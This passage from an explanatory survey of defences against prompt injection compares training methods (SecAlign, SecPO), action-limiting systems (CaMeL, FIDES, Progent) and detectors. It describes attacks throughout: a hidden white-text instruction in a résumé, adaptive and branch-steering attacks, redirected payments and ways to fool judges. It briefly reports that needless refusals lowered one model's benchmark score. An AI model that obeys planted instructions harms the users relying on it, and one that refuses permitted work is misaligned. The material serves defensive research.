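Chen and colleagues attribute this to injections that fit the task. In 68% of the refined injections, the planted request was closely related in meaning to the user's own. StruQ was trained on randomly chosen injections, so a question about cooking might come with data containing an instruction about dinosaurs. The model learned to ignore instructions that were out of place, which a request for a particular answer in a résumé is much less likely to be.

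### SecAlign: learning from the wrong answer

StruQ trains the model by minimising

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where x is the contaminated prompt and y_w the answer to the real instruction. The loss is small when the model gives y_w a high probability. Chen and colleagues argue in *SecAlign* that this is only half of what the model needs to learn, because the loss never mentions the answer the attacker wants. In an image classifier with a handful of labels, raising the probability of the right label lowers the others. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different answers of length L, so making one good answer likelier hardly affects most of the bad ones.

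SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. The researchers take an example from a public dataset and insert the instruction from a second, randomly chosen example into its data. The desired answer, y_w, is the answer to the first example, and the undesired answer, y_l, is the answer to the second. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or label anything. For the doctored résumé, x is the manager's question with the whole résumé, including the white sentence, y_w is "no" and y_l is "yes".

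The loss comes from a standard technique for teaching models human preferences, direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the corresponding probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

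In an invented example, the frozen copy answers the doctored résumé with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the model answers "no" 99% of the time and "yes" 1%. The first term is then 0.1 × log(0.99/0.20) = 0.16 and the second is 0.1 × log(0.01/0.80) = −0.44. Their difference is 0.60, so the loss is −log σ(0.60) = 0.44. At the same point StruQ's loss would be −log 0.99 = 0.01, so training would have almost stopped. SecAlign's loss could still fall much further, reaching about 0.20 if the chance of "yes" dropped to one in a million.

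The same difference shows up in real training. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the undesired answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. The strongest attacks succeeded against SecAlign 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. Neither model's win rate fell, and SecAlign changed less than 0.5% of the weights.

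Those figures come from 208 examples in which the injected task was always to print one particular word. Jia and colleagues object that resisting a single command is weak evidence that a model would resist the variety of real injections. In their tests, StruQ and SecAlign both substantially reduced models' general ability, a loss the win rates had not shown, and left the models vulnerable to existing attacks.

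### Meta-SecAlign and the cost in utility

Several of SecAlign's developers confirmed the loss of ability when they moved to larger models in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.3-70B with the original method and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the ordinary tasks, while the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

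The researchers traced much of the damage to a shortcut. SecAlign always planted the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the system message often contains instructions and the user's request follows them, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty answer. To remedy this, they planted the instruction at the start of the data in 45% of the examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% used forged answers, which have to come at the end.

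The other cause was that the public dataset contained answers from an old OpenAI model, so part of the training went into copying that model's style. Meta-SecAlign has the undefended model write both answers, responding to the clean prompt to produce y_w and to the injected instruction alone to produce y_l. The model doesn't need to be secure for either step, because neither involves a contaminated prompt. With answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, attacks on the SEP benchmark succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% with the model's own answers.

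Both changes were necessary on AgentDojo, where the 70B model completed 15.5% of the tasks with only one of them and 84.5% with both. That score is higher than the undefended model's, but the gain is peculiar to this Llama model, and the researchers could not fully explain it. On web-navigation tasks, the trained model scored 59.5%, against 62.2% without the defence. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent.

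Training a model to ignore instructions in its data also seems to make it better at handling such text. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the trained model got 78.9% right and the undefended one got 19.8%. Developers can also adjust the strength of the defence after training by blending the trained weights with the original ones.

One weakness of Meta-SecAlign that matters for a hiring manager is its handling of long documents. Most tests use a few hundred tokens of data or fewer, but *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. On long synthetic research papers, a simple hand-written attack got the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign to give the rating the attacker wanted every time. In the benchmark's résumé test, an undefended Llama-3.2-3B shortlisted the candidate 5% of the time without an attack, and 93% of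 the time when the document merely contained an instruction to do so.

The other weakness is that attackers can adapt. The gradient-guided attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70B model. Attacks that search for wording or train a model to write it succeed even more often, and the developers acknowledge that Meta-SecAlign does not withstand them.

### Attacks inside the training loop

SecAlign and StruQ use attacks that the researchers wrote before training began. Adversarial training, which comes from work on image classifiers, has the developer look for new attacks as the model changes. Its objective is

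min over θ of E[ max over x in C(x̂) of L(θ, x, y) ]

where x̂ is a clean example, C(x̂) is the set of all the attacked versions that an attacker could make from it, y is the correct response, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum finds the attack that does the most damage to the model with its current weights, θ. The outer minimum changes the weights to reduce that damage. In the résumé case, the inner step searches for the planted sentence most likely to produce "yes", and the outer step trains the model to answer "no" to it. The new weights have different weak spots, so the developer searches again.

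SecAlign replaces the search with a fixed recipe, A, and minimises E[L(θ, A(x̂), y)], because the search is too slow. The gradient-guided attack takes over 30 minutes per example, so one pass through 19,000 examples would take a single machine more than a year.

Training on a fixed set of attacks generalises worse than training against an attacker that adapts to the model, for two reasons. Once the model resists the fixed examples, the loss on them is small, so further training changes it little. The model can also reach that point by learning a feature the examples share, such as their position, instead of learning to ignore instructions in data generally. An adaptive attacker keeps searching for attacks that still work, so such a shortcut soon fails.

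*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made the search practical by using commercial models that answer many queries at once. For each training example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model being trained responds to them, and a judge model scores the responses and suggests improvements. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection goes into training. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B.

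They also changed the loss. DPO keeps the model close to the frozen copy's behaviour on contaminated prompts, and that is the behaviour the defence is supposed to remove. An ideal model would respond to a contaminated prompt exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one:

π_ideal(· | x̃) = π_undefended(· | x)

Nobody has such a model, but during training the developer has the clean prompt and the undefended model, so they can calculate the right-hand side. SecPO puts these probabilities in place of π_ref. If the undefended model answers "no" to the clean résumé 95% of the time and "yes" 5%, the loss on the doctored version before training is 0.93 instead of 0.69, and the first update is about a fifth larger. The update is not enlarged for examples where the planted text hardly affects the model, so training concentrates on those where it does the most harm.

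The researchers compared the two changes on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. For the larger model, they reused the injections that the search had found against the smaller one. They then ran two attacks not used in training. One evolves its injections over up to 800 attempts per case. The other trains an attacker model against the particular defence and makes ten attempts.

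| Training | Llama, evolved attack | Llama, trained attacker | Qwen, evolved attack | Qwen, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Searched attacks, DPO loss | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Searched attacks, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

Stronger training attacks therefore account for much of the gain, and the new loss for most of the rest. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability changed by less than a percentage point. It is less clear that the attacks have to be live, since reused injections protected Qwen about as well as live ones protected Llama, but only with the new loss. Training against a live attacker is also not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues mention another method, ARLAS, that did this and gained about 1% in security on AgentDojo.

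A related method gives the model more detailed feedback. A response to a contaminated prompt is often part right and part wrong. The model might describe the applicant's experience accurately and then recommend an interview because the résumé told it to. DPO compares whole answers and cannot point to the sentence at fault. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, let the model write its response to the contaminated prompt, and then have a frozen copy of the original model score every token as though it had read the clean one. The feedback on token z_t is

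A_t = log π_frozen(z_t | clean prompt, earlier tokens) − log π_θ(z_t | contaminated prompt, earlier tokens)

The sentence about experience scores well, because the frozen copy would also have written it. The recommendation scores badly.

Against a trained attacker, SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B had a 9.0% attack success rate, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. For a third method, which gave each response a single score from a judge model, the rate was 61.2%. That method was the safest of the three against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, at 0.7%, but it completed only 82.5% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, compared with 92.8% for the undefended model and 90.7% for SecOPD. SecOPD had been trained only on simple planted instructions. When Chen and colleagues trained it on their injections found by search instead, changing nothing else, the evolved attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

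### Speed, updates and silent failure

Once training is finished, the defence adds no step at run time, so the hiring manager waits no longer for an answer, whereas a sanitiser adds a second or two. The manager also still gets an answer when a résumé has been doctored. Training is the only preventive method so far with good results against attackers who adapt. On AgentDojo, the evolved attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the SecPO version of Qwen and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues rate their model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is far larger and has several other defences around it.

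The leading companies also train their models against attackers, but according to Chen and colleagues, production-scale adversarial training against prompt injection remains proprietary, and OpenAI has released only part of its materials, including the IH-Challenge data. Outsiders can still measure the side effects. AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents, includes 60 ordinary tasks alongside several hundred injection attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and the much smaller undefended Qwen completed 71.7%. The researchers found that needless refusals explained much of Claude's low score.

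New attacks are a problem for every defence, but a trained model takes longer to update than most other defences. A company can add an entry to a filter in minutes, whereas retraining Qwen on the ready-made injections took seven hours on eight GPUs, and the developer then has to check again that nothing else got worse. A company that rents its model must wait for the developer. If the weights are public, an attacker can train the resistance out.

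Like a warning or a sanitiser, a trained model fails without any sign. The attacks that still succeeded against SecPO mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's job. In one test, a project's README file listed an unrelated piece of code as a requirement for the tests to pass. The agent repaired the software, as the user had asked, but also wrote and ran the insecure code. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the model also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look further.

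SecOPD may make such failures harder to spot. It trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there, so the injection never appears in the reasoning. Peng and colleagues warn that this could make attacks harder to catch for detectors that read a model's reasoning.

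## How can limits on an agent's actions contain a successful attack?

Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but attackers who adapt still succeed some of the time, and an agent that obeys can send an email or move money before anyone notices. A third form of prevention assumes the model will sometimes obey. The developer puts ordinary code between the model and its tools, which are functions such as "read file" or "send email" that the application runs at the model's request. The code checks each tool call against fixed rules before running it. Liu and colleagues count such systems as prevention in LongPIBench.

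Developers similarly dealt with SQL injection by adopting parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a database command before anyone's input goes into it. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that code outside the model therefore has to separate them.

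### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models, a planner that takes the user's request and can use tools, and a reader that handles untrusted text without tools. The planner never receives that text.

Suppose the hiring manager asks an assistant to send Bob, a colleague, the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes has added a line telling any AI system that reads them to use a different address for Bob. In the two-model design, the planner chooses the right steps, but the reader returns the attacker's address, and the document goes there. The attacker has changed a value that one step uses without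 changing the steps themselves. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges this flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues showed with much the same request.

CaMeL protects both the steps and the values. The planner sees only the manager's request and writes the whole program before anything opens the notes. It uses a restricted form of the programming language Python, and the result looks roughly like this:

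```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, an ordinary program written for CaMeL, runs these lines in order. When it loads the notes, it adds tags, called capabilities, that record their source and who may read them. It then passes the notes to the reader, which must return something in the form of an email address. The planted line can affect which address comes back, but it can't add a step, because the lines to be run are already written and the reader has no tools.

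The interpreter also records that the address came from the notes, so the address carries the notes' tags. Before running the last line, it calls a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's version of the example, the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients. Bob's real address is allowed if he is one of the manager's approved contacts. The policy denies the attacker's address, so the assistant stops and can ask the manager to approve it.

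The policy doesn't detect the attack. If Bob were not an approved contact, his real address would trigger the same question, and the manager would have to know which address was right. But the manager at least sees the question, whereas a warning or a trained model fails without any visible sign.

CaMeL is also stricter than a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on a computer or network. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks where each message's contents and address came from.

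Information can still leak without appearing in any message. If the program requests a web page only when a private file contains a certain word, whoever runs the website learns something about the file from whether the request arrives. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated a leak of this kind against their own system, CaMeL, and another that worked by causing an error that stopped later steps. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL has a strict mode that addresses these cases by treating an action as dependent on whatever condition led to it.

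### Labels in FIDES, permissions in Progent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that also tracks where data came from. Each piece of data has a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and a label for confidentiality (the set of people who may read it). When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and its permitted readers are

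readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES then applies two basic rules. The integrity rule allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality rule allows information to be sent only if every recipient is already permitted to read it. In the example, the attacker is presumably not permitted to read Bob's document, so the confidentiality rule would stop the email even if a developer had forgotten the integrity rule.

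FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in how it plans. CaMeL writes the whole program in advance, while the model in FIDES chooses one step at a time and can see the results of earlier steps as long as they are trusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the rules block most of the consequential actions.

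Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains. For example, a user might ask the agent to check the latest emails and add a calendar event if anyone has proposed a meeting. FIDES can have a separate model, which has no tools, read the emails and return only yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a developer can allow the agent to act on it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a list of permitted tool calls for each task, rather than tracking the origin of data. A language model writes the list from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and ordinary code blocks any call that the list doesn't cover. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the agent doesn't need to send any, so the list can leave out sending email, and a planted instruction to forward the inbox then fails.

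The list sometimes has to change during a task, because an agent may learn what it needs to do only by reading, for instance, a to-do list. The language model can propose a new list, but it may by then have read the attacker's text. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the two lists. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that list P allows, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only when

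A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. In the example of Bob's document, emailing the address in the notes would require a new permission, so Progent would ask for approval before the email could be sent.

A developer can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent, whereas CaMeL requires a new agent built around its interpreter. However, Progent checks only the agent's tool calls and their arguments, so it can't distinguish an address the user typed from the same address in an attacker's document.

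### Results on AgentDojo

Most published figures for these systems come from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which researchers tested Meta-SecAlign. The tasks cover office work, banking, travel and Slack, a messaging service for teams. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the set with 97 realistic user tasks and 629 attack cases. The agent's tool calls change the simulated world, and the attacker's text appears where an outsider could normally put text, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that short programs determine the outcome by inspecting the simulated world afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved, so no language model is needed as a judge.

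Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended system, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended system.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four domains, compared with 50% for FIDES with its rules on and 42% for the ordinary agent under similar rules. Many of the losses were intentional. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are designed to prevent. Other losses came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score in the travel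 domain from 41% to 68%.

Progent reduced attack success against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% and left utility about the same. Shi and colleagues obtained this result with a simulated user who approved every proposed addition to the list of allowed actions. When a person reviewed the additions instead, no attack succeeded.

These figures don't rank the three systems, because the tests used different models and attacks. The tests also favour systems that plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, for example, a planner can plan to read the file and send the money before it sees the bill. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a system that can revise its plan during a task, also found six such tasks, and CaMeL completed none of them.

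In AgentDyn, every task requires the agent to adapt, and every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the shopper to log in first. With a GPT-4o agent and the standard hand-written attack, Li and colleagues measured the following:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
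| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate is uninformative here, since the agent also completed none of its user's tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to CaMeL's fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests in *AutoDojo* because, they argue, it needs extensive policies for each domain. Progent performed poorly with the larger number of tools, about 33 per task compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Its mistakes about which tools to permit accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost all the useful ones. It did better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, but that was still less than half the undefended model's rate.

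### A test against attackers who know the rules

Most of the attacks in these benchmarks predate the defences. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, argued that this made the results premature. Defences inside the model had also looked strong against fixed sets of attacks, until Nasr and colleagues broke most of those defences with adapted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues set out to test whether defences outside the model would hold against an attacker who knew the rules and tried to work around them.

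Their protocol has four kinds of attack: searching for text that gets a harmful action past the checks, faking the origin of data, persuading the user to approve something harmful, and probing for leaks. A tester would measure successful attacks, completed tasks, requests for approval and overhead, on both AgentDojo and a second benchmark.

The first run tested only Progent, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo domains. The attack targeted the language model that writes Progent's list of allowed actions. It described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the list.

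Averaged over three runs, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack may have done worse because the softer wording meant to fool the list-writer also made the agent less likely to act on it, in which case the low figure is partly the result of a weak attack. The office domain added nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

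Narisetty and colleagues did not test CaMeL, FIDES, stronger agents, attacks that use a model's weights to search for effective text, or attacks that stay entirely within permitted actions. They consider the last of these the obvious next experiment. They also ran the list-writer on the same small model, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with an attacker that sees only whether each attempt worked and has six rounds to improve the injection with a language model's help. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.7% against Progent. The Progent figure may be too low because, to save money, the researchers searched for attacks against a version that used a cheaper model to write its list of allowed actions. CaMeL was the most effective defence, but it also lost the most utility on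 four of the five models. Against DRIFT, the attacker raised its success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. DRIFT relies on a language model to judge instructions during the task, so the attacker can try to mislead that model.

### Harm within the rules

Rules about actions would not stop the attack in the original résumé. If the company rebuilt its screening application on CaMeL, the planner would write a program that has the reader determine whether the applicant has three years of PyTorch experience and then displays the answer. The white sentence would lead the reader to return "yes". The interpreter would record that the answer came from the résumé, but no sensible rule would forbid showing the manager the answer to their own question.

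Debenedetti and colleagues state that CaMeL does not aim to stop attacks where the harm lies in the text itself. Progent does not cover them either. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the model to write an empty summary. They note that a stricter rule could require the content of a message to be trusted as well as its recipient. But an agent under that rule could not send anyone a summary of an outsider's email. A document that contains false information but no instructions causes the same difficulty.

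An attacker can also get a harmful result from a permitted action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The file contains the amount and the account number, so an attacker who can edit it only has to change the account number to redirect the payment. A rule that accepts account numbers only from the user would stop the attack, but it would also stop the genuine payment. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about shopping, where an attacker may trick the agent into preferring one product among several valid choices. Progent can't block this, because buying any of them is within the task.

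The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because a planner can't predict exactly what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a program with branches for likely situations. The attacker can't add a branch, but a fake button or a hidden element on a web page can make the model that reads the screen misidentify the situation, so that the agent takes a dangerous branch already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering.

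*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that ties permissions to parts of the plan and checks the agent's requests to websites. The paper argues that checking requests alone is not enough, because an agent can enter a branch nobody anticipated while it still has permissions intended for another part of the task. It leaves open how its defence could check the meaning of free text or the effects of a request that looks valid.

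### Policies and approvals

All these systems depend on someone writing good rules. CaMeL's users or developers have to specify policies for each tool and keep them up to date. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't just add more AI, but he says that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him deeply nervous. FIDES needs correctly labelled data to apply its rules, and Narisetty and colleagues note that its deployed form treats unlabelled data as trusted. Labels can also be wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request.

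Progent has a language model do most of this work, which introduces other errors. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial text in a tool's output may lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver can flag the change, but it can't determine whether the user would want it.

A rule that covers one action at a time also can't express every requirement. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it can't establish that a later step will occur. CaMeLoT examines the whole program before it runs and sends the planner a description of any path that breaks a requirement. The early check also saves money, because blocking an action halfway through a long task wastes the work already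 done.

When the rules don't settle a case, a person decides. Only 6% of Progent's changes to its list on AgentDojo needed approval, but an agent that handles many tasks a day could still send many requests. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison thinks this can happen to anyone, and cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. In the example of Bob's document, the defence depends entirely on whether the manager looks at the address before clicking "approve", and an attacker can register one that looks almost the same as Bob's.

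## How does a detector decide that a text is suspicious?

A detector has to recognise an attack, whereas limits on an agent's actions can contain one that nobody has noticed. Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some measure how predictable a text is or look for typical wording, others test whether the text makes a model disobey its instructions, and others examine the model's internal states. The doctored résumé is hard for several of these to catch because its sentence in white text is short, fluent and harmless in itself.

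### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how poorly the model predicted a text x of n tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ), summed over i from 1 to n

A text's perplexity is higher when a language model gives its tokens lower probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low and random strings score very high. Researchers first used perplexity to catch jailbreaks that contain gibberish. Liu and colleagues extended it to prompt injection, reasoning that an instruction planted in data lowers the quality of the text.

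Averaging perplexity over a whole document can hide a short attack. Suppose a résumé of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and an applicant adds 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole document rises only to about 22. The windowed version of the method calculates perplexity separately for consecutive stretches of the text, so the stretch containing the gibberish would stand out. It flags the text if any stretch exceeds a threshold.

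The right threshold depends on the model that calculates the perplexity, so Liu and colleagues set it from clean data. The company collects résumés that it knows to be honest, calculates the perplexity of each, and chooses the lowest threshold t for which

(1/|X|) Σ 1[PPL(x) > t] ≤ α, summed over every clean résumé x in X

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and α is the false positive rate that the company will accept, such as 1%. At that rate, at most nine of 900 honest résumés may score above t. The windowed version needs its own threshold, because a long text has more windows and so more chances to exceed the threshold. The procedure works for any detector that produces a score, but it controls only false positives, and only on data that resembles the sample. If the company starts receiving résumés in another language, the rate may no longer be 1%.

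The number of attacks the detector misses depends on what attackers write. Perplexity measures fluency, and a planted instruction can be as fluent as the text around it. The white sentence is plain English, so a model predicts most of its words easily. A list of obscure software libraries in an honest résumé may well have a higher perplexity.

### Rules and guard classifiers

A rule-based detector compares a text with patterns that people wrote, such as phrases telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the indirect injections that lacked such phrases. The white sentence asks only for a "yes", so it resembles the attacks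 that the rules mostly missed. Munirathinam developed the tool himself but didn't use these benchmarks to design its rules.

Looser matching catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Munirathinam used a method for aligning genetic sequences to score how closely a text resembles a known attack, even when the attacker has substituted synonyms. On one public dataset, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.03 to 0.38. On 339 harmless prompts with attack-like vocabulary, it raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. Another of his detectors looks for sudden changes in writing style within a document. Its F1 score was a perfect 1 on synthetic documents but 0 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections.

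A guard classifier learns its patterns from examples. Developers label each text in a large collection as clean (y = 0) or injected (y = 1). They then fine-tune a small language model to output p, the probability that a text is injected, by minimising

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Once the model is in use, the application flags any text whose p exceeds a threshold. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard and a detector from the security company Protect AI both started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a general-purpose text model. Prompt Guard labels each text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Its second version is available with 22 million or 86 million parameters, whereas the models it protects have billions. Companies that run chat models also use guard classifiers to catch dangerous content.

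These classifiers often flag harmless text that discusses attacks or uses similar words. In 2025, Li, Liu, Zhang and Xiao presented PIGuard, a classifier designed to reduce these errors. They released it with a benchmark called NotInject, from which Munirathinam took his 339 harmless prompts.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tested Prompt Guard on clean data from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction. It flagged between 60% and 100% of the clean texts in each task. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a classifier on 500 clean and 500 contaminated news texts. This classifier flagged between 10% and 98% of the clean texts in each task, including 55% in the news task it was trained on. A classifier can apparently learn accidental features of its training set along with the signs of an injection.

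### Asking a language model to judge

Instead of training a detector, a developer can ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injected instruction, as PromptArmor does. GPT-4.1 did this well, but accuracy depends heavily on which model is the judge. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B, it flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts. Hung and colleagues tried the method with five open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the AUC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.92. The judge also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can write the injection to influence both the judge and the model it protects.

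### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Known-answer detection uses this weakness as evidence. If a text contains an instruction, a model that reads it may drop its own task and obey. The detector therefore gives a model a task with a known answer and checks whether the model still completes it:

1. The detector generates a secret key, k, of seven random characters.
2. It writes an instruction, s_d, telling a detection model, g, to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
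3. It adds the résumé after this instruction and runs the model.
4. It flags the résumé if the key is missing from the output.

In the notation used for other detectors, h(x) = 1 if g(s_d ⊕ x) does not contain k, and h(x) = 0 if it does. The model repeats the key when given an honest résumé, but the doctored résumé may make it write "yes" instead, and the detector then flags the résumé because the key is missing. The attacker can't include the key in the résumé, because the detector draws a new one at random.

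The method fails if the detection model is good at resisting injections. Qin and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.98 with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, which are easy to hijack. With three Qwen3 models the AUC was 0.50, because they repeated the key whether or not the text contained an attack. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem with models that StruQ and SecAlign had trained to ignore planted instructions. Used as detection models, these missed 99% and 95% of a set of optimised attacks, respectively. A model that ignores an attack during the check may still obey it during the real task, because whether a model obeys an instruction depends partly on the task. This happened with 5% of the missed attacks on the StruQ model and 4% on the SecAlign model.

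DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be more gullible. As in adversarial training, a simulated attacker looks for contaminated data, x̃, that gets past the detection model and still fools the main model, f. Let ℓ(y, ·) be a loss that is small when a model is likely to write y, and let y_l be the attacker's answer, as in SecAlign. The attacker's search is

max over x̃ of [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d ⊕ x̃)) − a · ℓ(y_l, f(s ⊕ x̃)) ]

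The first term is high when the detection model still repeats the key, and the second when the main model gives the attacker's answer. The defender then changes the weights of g to achieve

min over g of [ −mean ℓ(k, g(s_d ⊕ x̃)) + b · mean ℓ(k, g(s_d ⊕ x)) ]

The first term trains the detection model to omit the key when it processes contaminated data, and the second trains it to include the key when it processes clean data. The constants a and b, both set to 1, weight the two terms.

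Liu and colleagues alternated these steps for three rounds. To save time, they searched for one string that connects clean data to an injected task and works across many examples, rather than a new attack for every text. The process took about three hours on one GPU, which would cost about $0.90 to rent.

The trained detector flagged at most 1% of the clean data on any task and missed at most 7% of the attacks of any existing type. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the main model to do its task. Liu and colleagues also attacked the detector with texts optimised against it, assuming the attacker knew everything except the key. On six of the seven tasks, it missed at most 6% of these attacks, while a version trained without the simulated attacker missed between 16% and 43%.

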